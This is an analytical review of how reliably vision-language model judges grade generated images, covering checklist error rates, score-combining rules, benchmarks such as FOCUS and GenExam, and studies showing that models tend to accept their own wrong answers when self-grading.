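With a longer checklist, the judge accepts fewer images with one fault, but only because it accepts fewer images of every kind. Whatever the checklist's length, the judge is about 3.2 times as likely to accept a perfect image as one with a single fault. Perfect images also become rarer as prompts grow. Kamath and colleagues had people check images that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated for GenEval 2, where each prompt contains three to ten objects, attributes and relations. The model got 84.4% of these elements right but only 31.0% of whole prompts.

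### When errors share a cause

Real errors are not independent. Suppose 10% of images are dark or cluttered, and the judge wrongly fails 32% of met items in those images and 2% in the rest. Its average false-failure rate is still 5%, but it accepts 77% of perfect eight-item images, compared with 66% if errors were independent, because many of its errors fall on the same few images.

KnowVis allows a rough check of how item errors add up, because it reports agreement per image (88.1% in the first run) as well as per item. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly failed 1.8% of met items in that run, and a sample of the checklists averaged 5.8 required items. If its errors were independent, it would reject about 10% of the images that people passed in full. The published figures imply that it rejected 13 of 183, or 7%. For the second run, the same calculation predicts 20%, and the published figures imply 23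 of 183, or 13%. The rates could be lower than predicted because errors on the same image share causes, or because the images that passed had shorter or easier checklists.

When errors share a cause, a faulty image is more likely to pass. If two of eight items were unmet and the judge's errors were independent, the image would pass about 7% of the time. But if both faults are missing fingers, a judge that overlooks one will probably overlook the other. If it always missed both or neither, the image would pass 22% of the time.

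Answering all the items in one call may give their errors another shared cause. People who rate several qualities at once often let a general impression influence every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, mainly give their text judges one criterion at a time for this reason. For essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports an average residual correlation of 0.26 between a judge's scores for different traits, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across twelve judges. Human raters showed halo effects too, often stronger ones, and the measured size depended heavily on how the scores were calibrated.

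A halo effect would tend to make the judge answer "yes" on a single unmet item when the rest of the image is good. Suppose it raised the false-pass rate for that item from 30% to 45% and cut false failures on the other items from 5% to 2%. The judge would then accept 85% of images that meet all eight items on a checklist, and 39% of images that miss one. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for image checklists.

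Asking all the questions in a single call can also improve answers. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) finds that asking vision-language models several questions together, rather than one at a time, improves some answers and worsens others. It proposes letting the model reuse its earlier reading of the image for later questions, while hiding the other questions when it writes each answer. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a simpler compromise, in which the judge answers questions together only if they are at the same level of dependency. For example, it could check which objects are present before checking their colours.

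Using a second judge doesn't make errors independent either. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer. On the text criteria where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. If two image judges' errors overlap this much, requiring both to pass each item will remove few false passes.

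### What each combining rule hides

A strict pass is only one way to combine the items. The table compares six rules on two invented images, each with ten items. For the first image, the judge gives nine items a 0.95 probability of being met and one item 0.05. For the second, it gives every item 0.80. For rules that require a yes or no, any probability above 0.5 counts as a yes.

| Rule | One clear failure | Some doubt about every item | What the rule can hide |
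|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items passed | 0.90 | 1.00 | Which requirement failed |
| Strict pass | Fail | Pass | How unsure the judge was |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.86 | 0.80 | A clear failure among many passes |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.71 | 0.80 | A clear failure on a long list |
| Weighted share, with the failed item counting five times | 0.64 | 1.00 | Failures on items with little weight |
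| Veto on selected items | Fail only if the failed item has a veto | Pass | Any failure on the other items |

The second image passes under strict grading, but it may not meet every requirement. If the probabilities are accurate and independent, the chance that it meets all ten is 0.80^10, or about 11%.

Soft-TIFA, the scoring method in GenEval 2, uses both kinds of mean. If p is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer, the two scores for N questions are

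arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) ÷ N

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean of the item probabilities estimates the share of prompt elements that are right in the image. The geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the image matches the whole prompt, since one low probability lowers it sharply.

Kamath and colleagues tested how well each score separates images that people judged fully correct from the rest. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the geometric mean's AUROC was 94.5%, slightly higher than those of the arithmetic mean (93.0%), VQAScore (92.4%) and the original TIFA (91.6%).

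The geometric mean can overstate the percentage of images that are fully correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged 44.6 on the geometric mean, but people found only 31.0% of its images fully correct. Its arithmetic mean was 82.8, much closer to that measure's own target of 84.4. One reason the geometric mean was too high is that taking the Nth root reduces the effect of a failed item, especially on longer lists. If one item has a probability of 0.05 and the others 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.36 with three items but 0.71 with ten.

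ComfyClaw's results therefore need to be read with the choice of mean in mind. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and Z-Image-Turbo as the image model, Li and colleagues report 62.0 on GenEval 2 and 91.1 on DPG-Bench, a test with long, dense prompts. The GenEval 2 score is a geometric mean and the DPG-Bench score is an arithmetic mean, so the gap does not directly show which prompts were harder. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports both means for GenEval 2, making it easier to tell whether a method fixes scattered errors or fully satisfies more prompts.

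The best rule also depends on what the checklist is for. Yu and colleagues use a strict pass for prompts that test one piece of knowledge, but average the required items for open-ended prompts that can involve several. They score ordinary visual instructions, such as colour and layout, with weighted items. A user can weight "exactly three pigs" more heavily than the lighting, but a false failure on that item then lowers the score more.

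Another choice is how to score a question that does not apply. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), the judge can answer "irrelevant", which counts as zero by default. If a requested sphere is missing, the question "Is the sphere blue?" also scores zero, so one fault is counted twice. This lowers the average but does not change a strict pass-or-fail result, because the image has already failed for the missing sphere. The judge is also told to answer "irrelevant" when the question cannot be answered from the image, so a requirement that is met but partly hidden can score zero.

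### How ComfyClaw reaches 0.90 with a failed item

An image that passes nine of ten items and gets an overall score of 9 just reaches ComfyClaw's success cut-off of r = 0.90. The overall score makes up 40% of r, so it affects how many items an image can fail and still reach the cut-off.

| Overall score | Share of items needed for r = 0.90 | Shortest list that can include a failure |
|---|---|---|
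| 10 | 83.3% | 6 items |
| 9 | 90.0% | 10 items |
| 8 | 96.7% | 30 items |
| 7 or lower | Cannot reach 0.90 | None |

An image that fails one requirement on a six-item list still counts as a success if it gets a 10 overall, while an image that passes every item but gets a 7 overall has an r of 0.88 and counts as a failure.

One of the paper's own examples, the run for "four purple lions", probably ended with a failed item. Its r rose from 0.33 to 0.91, a value that an image passing every item could not get. The judge's instructions require a whole-number overall score, so r for such an image would be 0.92 with an 8 or 0.96 with a 9. Six passes out of seven with an overall score of 10 would fit 0.91, as would ten out of eleven with a 9. The failed item could be a real fault or a false failure.

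Tolerating one failure does protect good images from the judge's mistakes. The next table again uses a false-pass rate of 30%, a false-failure rate of 5% and independent errors, but now with ten items. In the ComfyClaw row, the overall score is always 9. In the veto rows, two items have a veto and the rule ignores the other eight.

| Rule | Perfect images accepted | Images with one fault accepted |
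|---|---|---|
| Strict pass | 60% | 19% |
| r of at least 0.90 | 91% | 72% |
| Two vetoes, with the fault on a veto item | 90% | 29% |
| Two vetoes, with the fault on another item | 90% | 90% |

Compared with a strict pass, ComfyClaw's cut-off saves about three in ten perfect images from rejection but accepts nearly four times as many images with one fault. Vetoes are a better compromise if the user can say which requirements matter most. For the clock and the pigs, a wrong count or position could fail the image outright, while a doubtful patch of glass would only lower the score.

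### Reliable on average, unreliable on one image

As the stable KnowVis rankings suggested, a judge can be accurate enough to compare image models but too inaccurate to grade a single image reliably. Suppose model A meets 80% of requirements and model B meets 70%, and the judge checks one item on each of 1,000 images per model. With the same error rates as before, it will pass about 82% of A's items and 75.5% of B's. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.5, but random variation would put the models in the wrong order less than once in 1,000 such comparisons.

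If the judge grades two images on eight items each, one perfect and one with a single fault, the perfect image gets more yeses only 59% of the time. The two tie 31% of the time, and the faulty image gets more yeses the remaining 10%.

Tests with real judges show a similar difference. In DV-World, Meng and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.82 agreement per item and 0.85 per task, and ranked five agents perfectly, though these are different statistics. *VideoFDB* (2026), which tests conversational agents that respond to video, used Llama-70B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. On how well responses were grounded in the video, a single judge's score had a reliability of only 0.50, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between judges. The paper therefore compares systems on this quality only by their averages over 105 clips.

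Earlier question-based methods also had trouble ranking individual images. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) tested whether automatic scores ranked images in the order expected from their errors. Methods including TIFA and the Davidsonian checklist did not significantly outperform the much simpler CLIPScore, particularly on a hard set of errors that image models made naturally.

Averaging does not remove errors that consistently favour one system. In the example with models A and B, suppose B's faults are subtler and the judge passes 60% of them instead of 30%. It will then pass 84.5% of B's items and 82% of A's, so the worse model ranks first. Adding more images would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

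The original GenEval's object detector produced this kind of error. In Kamath and colleagues' audit, people judged 93.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures correct, compared with 92.4% for Qwen-Image and 87.7% for Bagel. Their GenEval scores were 75.4%, 81.4% and 78.8%, which put Gemini last of the three instead of first.

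## How far can an overall quality score be trusted?

An overall score usually separates poor images from good ones, but it often stays the same when an otherwise good image has one clear fault. This matters in ComfyClaw, where the overall score makes up 40% of the number used to choose which image the user gets. Later attempts in a loop often look good already and may differ only in a detail, such as the number of pigs.

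### Adding one fault to a good image

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, which introduces the FOCUS benchmark. They used Gemini 3 Pro Image to generate images from 750 prompts in seven existing benchmarks, then reviewed the results by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote instructions for adding a particular kind of error, and Gemini 3 Pro Image followed them to edit the images. For example, a shop sign that should read "COFFEE" might read "COEFEE", or a shadow might point towards the light.

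Annotators compared each edited picture with the original and discarded edits that were too obvious or made no sense. They kept 1,844 pictures with a subtle but real fault, which should lower the score, and 519 with a harmless change, which should not. FOCUS also includes 1,726 altered written answers about images, for a total of just over 4,000 examples.

Four judges graded the images using the same instructions and their highest reasoning settings. For a plain score, each judge sees the prompt and one image, writes a short explanation and gives a mark from 1 to 5. It grades the original and edited images separately. Khan and colleagues count a fault as missed if the two marks are the same.

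They also tried more structured methods, each with its own definition of a miss:

- **Scoring along named axes.** The judge gives separate marks for qualities such as prompt adherence, image quality, accuracy and completeness. A miss means that no mark relevant to the fault changed.
- **Comparing two images.** The judge sees the original and the edited version together, in both orders, and may call them equally good. A miss means that it did not choose the original alone.
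- **Scoring against a correct image.** The judge uses the original as a reference. A miss means that it gave the faulty version full marks.

The first four columns of figures show the share of real faults each judge missed. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often a harmless edit changed the result, as a range over the four judges.

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Harmless edits that changed the result |
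|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 46.2% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.8% | 32% to 45% |
| Score along named axes | 33.0% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 46.5% | 40% to 57% |
| Score against a correct image | 21.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 27.8% | 64% to 70% |
| Plain comparison of two images | 31.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% | 32.8% | 65% to 80% |
| Comparison along named axes | 17.7% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.9% | 81% to 89% |

With plain scoring, three of the four judges gave the faulty image the same mark as the original more than half the time. Giving the judges a guide to what each mark means did not help, as they still missed 46% to 56% of the faults. ComfyClaw's judge has a guide like this. The true miss rates may be higher than the table shows, because the metric counts any change in the mark as a detected fault, even an increase.

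A judge may detect a fault without changing its mark. On a five-point scale, for example, it could detect a misspelt sign and still give both versions a 4. To check for this, Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the Gemini judge's explanations for any mention of an error. Some explanations named an error that the mark did not reflect, more often in scoring than in comparison. But counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly.

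ComfyClaw's ten-point scale might therefore reflect some faults that would be lost on a five-point scale, but it would not help with faults the judge never noticed. Passing the judge's written descriptions of faults to the agent, as ComfyClaw does, is still worthwhile because they sometimes contain information that the score lacks.

### Scores that change for no good reason

A change in the plain score is only weak evidence that something is wrong with the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plain score changed in 53.8% of the faulty cases, but also in 45.3% of the cases with harmless edits. The gap between these two rates was 8 to 14 percentage points for each of the four judges.

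The table shows that judges caught more faults when they scored along named axes, but they also changed their marks more often after harmless edits. The gap between the two rates remained at 9 to 14 points. Khan and colleagues suggest that named axes make judges too sensitive to small differences. The metric also gives judges several chances to change a mark instead of one.

These rates don't account for the size and direction of each score change. If a judge lowers the scores of faulty images by two points but moves those of harmless ones up or down by one, its scores are more useful than the gaps suggest.

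The results for comparing two images are harder to interpret. Judges chose a winner in most harmless pairs, even though they could have called the images equally good. Khan and colleagues think this is because a judge comparing two candidates tends to prefer one of them. But the judges may have specifically preferred the original. If the paper's definition of a miss also applies to the harmless pairs, judges comparing along named axes chose the original in 81% to 89% of them, and every judge did so more often than when the edit had added a real fault.

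A judge that merely avoided ties would choose the edited image about as often as the original. But some of the apparent success of pairwise comparison could come from judges responding to traces of the editing, such as slightly softer textures, rather than to the faults. Comparing each faulty image with a harmlessly edited one would help separate these two explanations, since both images would have been through the editor.

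Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison with named axes, and it missed the fewest faults. But a loop that used it to decide whether a new attempt was better than the last would often detect differences that do not matter.

### Which faults the judges missed

In both scoring and pairwise comparison, the judges had the most trouble with physically implausible images, such as a glass that falls to the floor without breaking. This fits the low scores for physical realism in ViVerBench. To notice such a fault, a judge has to work out what should have happened. The easiest faults to notice were incoherent scenes, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon, which are visible almost anywhere in the picture.

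Faults in written text were unexpectedly hard to catch when the judge had the correct image as a reference, possibly because the reference was nearly identical to the image being judged. When Khan and colleagues used a correct image that looked different instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate across all kinds of fault fell from 22% to 16%, and Qwen3.5's fell from 28% to 17%. Most generation loops have no correct image to use as a reference, because producing one is the task.

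More reasoning did not reliably help. Khan and colleagues repeated the best scoring and comparison methods with low, medium and high reasoning settings. Medium worked best for scoring images, while high led to many misses. More reasoning generally made image comparisons worse but helped with scoring written answers, so the effect depends on the task. Khan and colleagues had no access to the models' reasoning and could not explain the pattern. Because the main results use the highest setting, they may understate what these judges can do.

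Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest faults in every row of the table, but the test may not be neutral. Gemini also wrote the editing instructions for the faults, which could have made them easier or harder for a Gemini judge to spot. A general preference for the Gemini family's style would not favour either version of a picture, because an image model from that family drew both. FOCUS has no images from another generator that would settle whether the test is neutral.

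### Other evidence for comparing two images

*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for pairwise comparison when it tested models against people's preferences instead of inserted faults. Small open models judged pairs of images for which people had already chosen the better one, either by scoring each image separately or by comparing the two directly.

The judging method can matter more than the choice of judge. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored each image separately, it matched people's preferences on 49.1% of pairs in a test of image generation and 58.3% in a test of image editing. When it compared the two images directly, it matched them on 60.5% and 83.7%. Another small model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, reached 87.2% on the editing test by comparing images, while GPT-5 reached 75.5% by scoring them separately.

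Separate scores were also less stable than comparisons. Li, Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct five times on the same images and measured how consistently it preferred the same one. On the editing test, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58 for separate scores and 0.71 for comparisons. If this instability also affects larger judges, some of the changes after harmless edits in FOCUS may be ordinary variation between runs.

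Older models showed the same result. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V mostly on written answers about images. Its scores correlated at 0.49 with people's ratings, while its choices between two answers matched people's 77% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them. An early Gemini model gave most answers about 4 out of 5 and rarely used the lowest marks. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are useful only as history.

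Comparing two images can show which is better, but not whether either is good enough to accept, and better models will not change this. If the prompt asks for three pigs and the images show four and five, the judge may correctly prefer the one with four, even though both fail.

### Why other studies report high correlations

Some studies find that a judge's scores follow people's ratings closely, which seems to contradict FOCUS. In *GenExam*, the benchmark of exam-style drawings, GPT-5's scores for images by GPT-Image-1 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the experts' average ratings, and Gemini 3 Flash's scores correlated equally well.

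Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, report an even higher figure. They study prompts that contain figures of speech, such as "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up." A correct picture shows an island but no dragon. GPT-5.5 answers four multiple-choice questions about each image:

1. Is the intended subject there?
2. Has the model avoided drawing the thing that the subject is compared to?
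3. Does the scene make sense?
4. Does the picture convey the meaning of the comparison?

Each of the four answers earns 0 to 3 points, and a weighted average of them gives the V-Score, which runs from 0 to 100. On 30 images, the V-Score had a rank correlation of 0.939 with the average ratings of 12 people who answered the same questions.

The correlation is strong, but with only 30 images, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.86 to 0.97. Averaging 12 people's ratings also removes much of their individual disagreement, so the V-Score would probably match any one person's ratings less closely.

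A high correlation is much easier to reach when the images differ widely in quality, as they did in the *GenExam* benchmark. Only 13.1% of GPT-Image-1's images were fully correct, but with partial credit they averaged 62.2 out of 100. A judge can reach a high correlation by telling a nearly correct chemical diagram from a badly wrong one, even if it sometimes misses a single wrong atom.

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with true quality even if the judge often misranks two similar images. Suppose the true quality of a set of images has a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is then 0.93. But if two images are identical except that one has a fault that lowers its true quality by half a point, the judge gives the faulty image the lower score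 only 64% of the time, assuming its errors on the two images are independent and normally distributed.

The correlation also depends on which images the judge scores. If a loop has already removed the bad ones, so that true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the same judge with the same errors has a correlation of 0.45. A high correlation on a mixed batch is therefore weak evidence that a judge can choose well between the last few attempts in a loop.

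In *GenExam*, the judge's correctness score, which runs from 0 to 1, differs from the experts' score by 0.10 on average. Its checklists average 6.9 questions, so a typical question is worth about 0.14. The average error is therefore about 70% of the value of one question, which can make it hard to tell a perfect image from one with a single fault.

The V-Score differed from people's ratings by an average of 6.3 points. Drawing an unwanted dragon can lower the score by up to 30 points, so a judge with this average error can still identify most of the serious cases. But a small flaw that makes the scene slightly less plausible lowers the score by about 7 points, roughly the size of the average error.

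Another reason not to treat these results as support for a single overall score is that, unlike ComfyClaw, neither study asked the judge for one number based on a general impression. In *GenExam*, 70% of the score comes from yes/no questions written for each prompt, and the rest comes from separate ratings for spelling, logical consistency and readability. The V-Score is built entirely from questions. The high correlations support using well-written questions at least as much as they support using an overall score.

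Ma and colleagues also show that a checklist can fail when its questions are poor. They had GPT-5.5 write five ordinary checklist questions for each of 40 prompts, without telling it which words were figurative. Of 200 images from five generators, 168 got full marks, and the checklist scores barely correlated with the V-Score (−0.04). If a prompt mentions a dragon figuratively, a checklist that asks whether a dragon is present rewards the mistake that the V-Score penalises. Both methods used GPT-5.5 as the judge, so the difference came mostly from what the questions asked. A single overall score might also penalise the misplaced dragon, but Ma and colleagues did not test one.

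### Scoring how an image looks

An overall score usually includes a judgment of how the image looks, and that judgment may have no right answer. The best recent evidence on how models handle such judgments comes from written critiques of photographs, not from grades for generated images. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) compares critiques by nine vision-language models with critiques by forum members, using photographs from 1,227 posts on r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback.

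GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 then judged whether the model's critique or the forum member's would be more useful to the photographer. All four agreed that the strongest models wrote better critiques than the forum members, but they disagreed about weaker models. GPT-4o preferred InternVL3-8B's critique to the human one in 81% of pairs, while GPT-5.5 preferred it in 38% of the same pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12% and Claude Opus 5 in 9%.

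The judges disagreed about the critiques' value but largely agreed about their content. When they rated how similar the two critiques were in substance, from 1 to 5, pairs of judges were within one point of each other 98% of the time. Four judges could similarly agree on everything visible in a picture of a clock and three pigs and still give it very different quality scores. Changing the judge could then change which images reach ComfyClaw's cut-off, even if every checklist answer stayed the same.

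Each judge also preferred the models' critiques less often, by 6 to 19 percentage points, when the models had to write shorter ones. This length bias has no direct equivalent for images, but it shows that a quality judgment can depend on features that nobody asked the judge to reward.

The critiques suggest how a model might arrive at an overall score. Forum members were selective, and only 48% of their critiques mentioned composition, compared with more than 97% for every model. Smaller models tended to present likely flaws as deliberate choices and stayed positive throughout, while people identified problems and suggested fixes. A judge that did the same as these models could describe a badly lit clock as "moody" and give the image a high score.

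Some of what the models wrote also had little to do with the photograph. When Ghiasvand and colleagues gave them only the title and description of each post, their critiques were almost as similar to the human ones, by a measure of topic overlap, as critiques written with the photograph. The stronger models depended more on the photograph. The prompt could similarly influence a judge of generated images, as it did in FineGRAIN.

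Asking a model to look harder for visual flaws can make it report too many. *WeGenBench* (2026) describes several attempts to automate aesthetic grading. Open-ended observation led the judge into "nitpicking", and hallucinated details accumulated over its long answers. Comparing images in pairs didn't solve the problem, because the open models available couldn't reliably detect minor deformations. ComfyClaw's judge also has to list faults, so it could exaggerate or invent them, or miss small ones.

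### What the score adds to a checklist

An overall score can, in principle, cover faults that no item on the checklist mentions. A checklist for the clock and the three glass pigs would probably have no item for shadows that point the wrong way or bent clock hands. But judges in FOCUS missed physically implausible details more often than any other kind of fault. The overall score is therefore least reliable on one of the kinds of fault where it is most needed to supplement a checklist.

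For requirements on the checklist, a direct question is probably a better test than an overall score, because it directs the judge to the item in question. The judges in KnowVis missed 20% to 31% of unmet items, while those in FOCUS missed 46% to 55% of faults when giving a plain score. The images, faults and instructions differ, and FOCUS did not test checklists, so these figures cannot show how much better the direct question is.

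A measure of general appeal is useful when it covers appearance and the checklist covers the requirements. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a model trained on about five million human choices between images. Its scores reflected what people like about an image's appearance, but largely missed requirements such as including every requested object. When the researchers trained an image generator using only these scores, the scores kept rising while the real quality of the images levelled off and then fell. Combining the scores with checklists worked better, and people preferred the resulting generator to the original. This model was trained on human preferences, so a vision-language model that is simply asked for a mark out of ten may add less.

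Adding quality ratings can also improve agreement with experts only slightly. In *GenExam*, the checklist score alone had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the experts' ratings, and adding ratings for spelling, logic and readability raised it to 0.82. Those three ratings had narrow definitions, which probably made them easier to give consistently than a single overall score.

The evidence supports using an overall score to choose between images that pass the same checklist items, but not to make up for a failed item. Even between images that pass the same items, a one-point difference means little. In FOCUS, the plain score changed after about a third to almost half of the harmless edits. Yet in ComfyClaw, a one-point difference is enough to decide which of two such images the user gets.

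## Does it matter that the model is grading its own work?

Self-grading matters when the work is text. Models tend to accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, and they rate their own image captions higher than other judges do. Very little is known about whether they also favour images they drew or directed. The most direct comparison found no favouritism, but it was small and used no human labels.

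### Why checking could be easier than drawing

The argument for self-grading is that checking a picture takes less skill than producing it. A model drawing three glass pigs has to get the number, material and position right in the same image, but to check the number it only has to count. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) call it a widely accepted hypothesis that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and they base a training method on it.

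Studies of unified models describe a gap between understanding images and drawing them. *UniCorn* (2026) reports that these models can point out errors in an image yet fail to draw the same scene correctly. It calls this "conduction aphasia", after a disorder in which people understand speech but struggle to repeat it. *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* (2025) reports mismatch scores of nearly 60% between the two abilities, and uses the stronger understanding to train the weaker drawing. In one *IMUG-Bench* example, a model's images get worse over a conversation while its answers about them stay correct.

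In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue against self-grading because checking an answer is easier than producing it only when there is a shortcut. For example, you can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, without solving the equation. Questions about pictures rarely offer such a shortcut. To check the answer "three pigs", a model has to count the pigs again, and if it overlooked a half-hidden pig the first time, it will probably do so again.

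Both arguments can be right about image generation because they apply to different faults. Checking can catch the image model's accidental mistakes, but it is likely to repeat an error if the judge misread the prompt or can't make out the relevant detail.

### Leniency, self-preference and own-error dependence

A judge that passes half of its own faulty work may be lenient towards all models' work. It may have a self-preference, rating its own work higher whether that work is good or bad. Or it may show own-error dependence, accepting its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes. The hypothetical acceptance rates below show how the three differ.

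| Judge | Own correct work | Others' correct work | Own faulty work | Others' faulty work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient towards everyone | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers its own work | 95% | 80% | 50% | 35% |
| Misses its own errors | 90% | 90% | 50% | 30% |

A test that covers only the judge's own faulty work would give 50% in every row. The distinction matters because stricter instructions might fix the lenient judge, while the other two are better replaced by a different model. The categories also overlap, because a judge that prefers its own work will accept more of its own mistakes.

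Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this for checklists, though only on text. Twelve language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded their own and each other's answers. For each judge, the main measure is

ratio = (share of its own failed items that it passes) ÷ (average share of unrelated models' failed items that it passes)

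A ratio of 1 means that the judge doesn't favor its own output, however lenient it is overall. Pombal and colleagues call the effect self-preference bias, but the ratio uses only failed items, so it measures own-error dependence as defined above.

One test used requirements that a program can check, such as writing without commas. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it, and GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 had a plausible range of 0.48 to 2.53. In a coding test, most ratios were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. That ratio overstates the problem, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the coding items correctly, though its few errors fell mostly on its own code. A strong programmer's remaining mistakes are also harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four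 groups and zero in the easiest.

The grading method also affected the bias. Open models that graded one item at a time, as GEMS does, favoured their own output slightly more than when they graded the whole list at once. Choosing between two answers produced much more bias than using a checklist. That bias matters less when a loop compares two of its own attempts, since both come from the same system.

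### Wrong answers about medical images

Jin and colleagues ran the most thorough test that uses images. Six small open models answered questions from five medical datasets, about topics such as diseases, anatomy and measurements. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, with the image, the question and the proposed answer, but not the correct answer.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The published balanced accuracy, about 55%, implies that they also accepted about 81% of their right answers, so a "correct" verdict was weak evidence that an answer was right. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the models accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones, a pattern Jin and colleagues call the verification mirage.

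Each of the six models judged every wrong answer, including its own, to test whether the models were lenient towards everyone or especially towards themselves. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. The judges did not know which model had written which answer. A statistical model then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were.

Jin and colleagues expressed the remaining difference as an odds ratio for each judge, ranging from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers (odds of 1.5 to 1), it would accept about 78% of comparable wrong answers of its own at the lowest ratio and about 93% at the highest.

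| Judge | Own wrong answers accepted | Odds ratio for own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 3.17 | 14.0 points | 13.1 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9% | 5.38 | 36.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4% | 2.37 | 5.8 points | 12.9 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4% | 8.53 | 13.0 points | 14.0 points |
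| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 2.32 | 18.7 points | 4.8 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9% | 4.36 | 18.1 points | 8.1 points |

The last two columns come from a separate test of whether ordinary self-preference could explain the result, using 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the judges favoured their own wrong answers by 17.6 percentage points and their own right answers by 10.5, so self-preference could account for about 60% of the effect. The other 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0) are specific to errors.

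The judges differ widely around that average. Gemma-4-E4B favoured its own answers much more when they were wrong, while Phi-4-Multimodal did the opposite. When Jin and colleagues tested each judge separately on the odds scale, no judge's difference was statistically clear. The judges also accept most right answers whatever their source, which leaves less room to favour their own right answers and may exaggerate the gap. All six judges show own-error dependence, but it is less certain how much of it comes from repeating the original misperception.

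Most errors also remained after repeated checking. Over five rounds, the model received the judge's verdict and explanation, with a request to look again and provide a corrected answer. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong, and still accepted, at the end. Only 1.5% to 5.9% had become right. Some right answers became wrong, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

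### Why hiding the answer was not enough

Hiding the proposed answer, so that it can't sway the judge, let through more wrong answers than ordinary judging when Jin and colleagues tested it. The model answered the question again from the start, and software compared the two answers. When the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. By a stricter count, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. Accepting an answer when the second attempt agreed with it let through 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

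When Jin and colleagues swapped the image for a similar one, the judges still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. The verdicts depended somewhat on the image, but this barely helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Trying to make the judge rely more on the image, by marking the relevant part or cropping to it, did not reliably improve its grading either.

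Giving judges a fact that settled the question helped more. In a small test, judges had to say where a marked region lay in an image, such as in the left or right half. They were right in 48% of attempts without help, 44% when told the region's vertical position, and 57% when told its horizontal position. The same pattern held for questions about top and bottom. That last figure of 57% is low for a question whose answer the judges had been given, though some of the failures were unreadable replies.

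A test of Phi-4-Multimodal shows that a judge may do little to check the answer it is given. The researchers took pairs of incompatible answers to the same question and presented each answer separately to the model as the proposed one. The model accepted both answers in 187 of 255 pairs, and in 63 of the 68 pairs where one answer was "yes" and the other "no".

*Verification Mirage* proposes a remedy, MirageCheck, which rechecks only the answers the judge has accepted. It uses the same model throughout but controls what the model can see at each step. Suppose the question is how many dark spots a scan shows, and the model has accepted the answer "two".

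1. **Contrast.** The model answers again without seeing "two", and says "three". A call without the image turns the disagreement into a neutral instruction, such as "List each separate dark spot and say where it is."
2. **Measure.** A fresh call gets the image and the instruction, but neither answer. It records what is there, and the software freezes that record.
3. **Bind.** A final call gets the record and both answers in random order, without knowing which was the original. It picks the answer that the record supports. The original stays accepted only if it wins.

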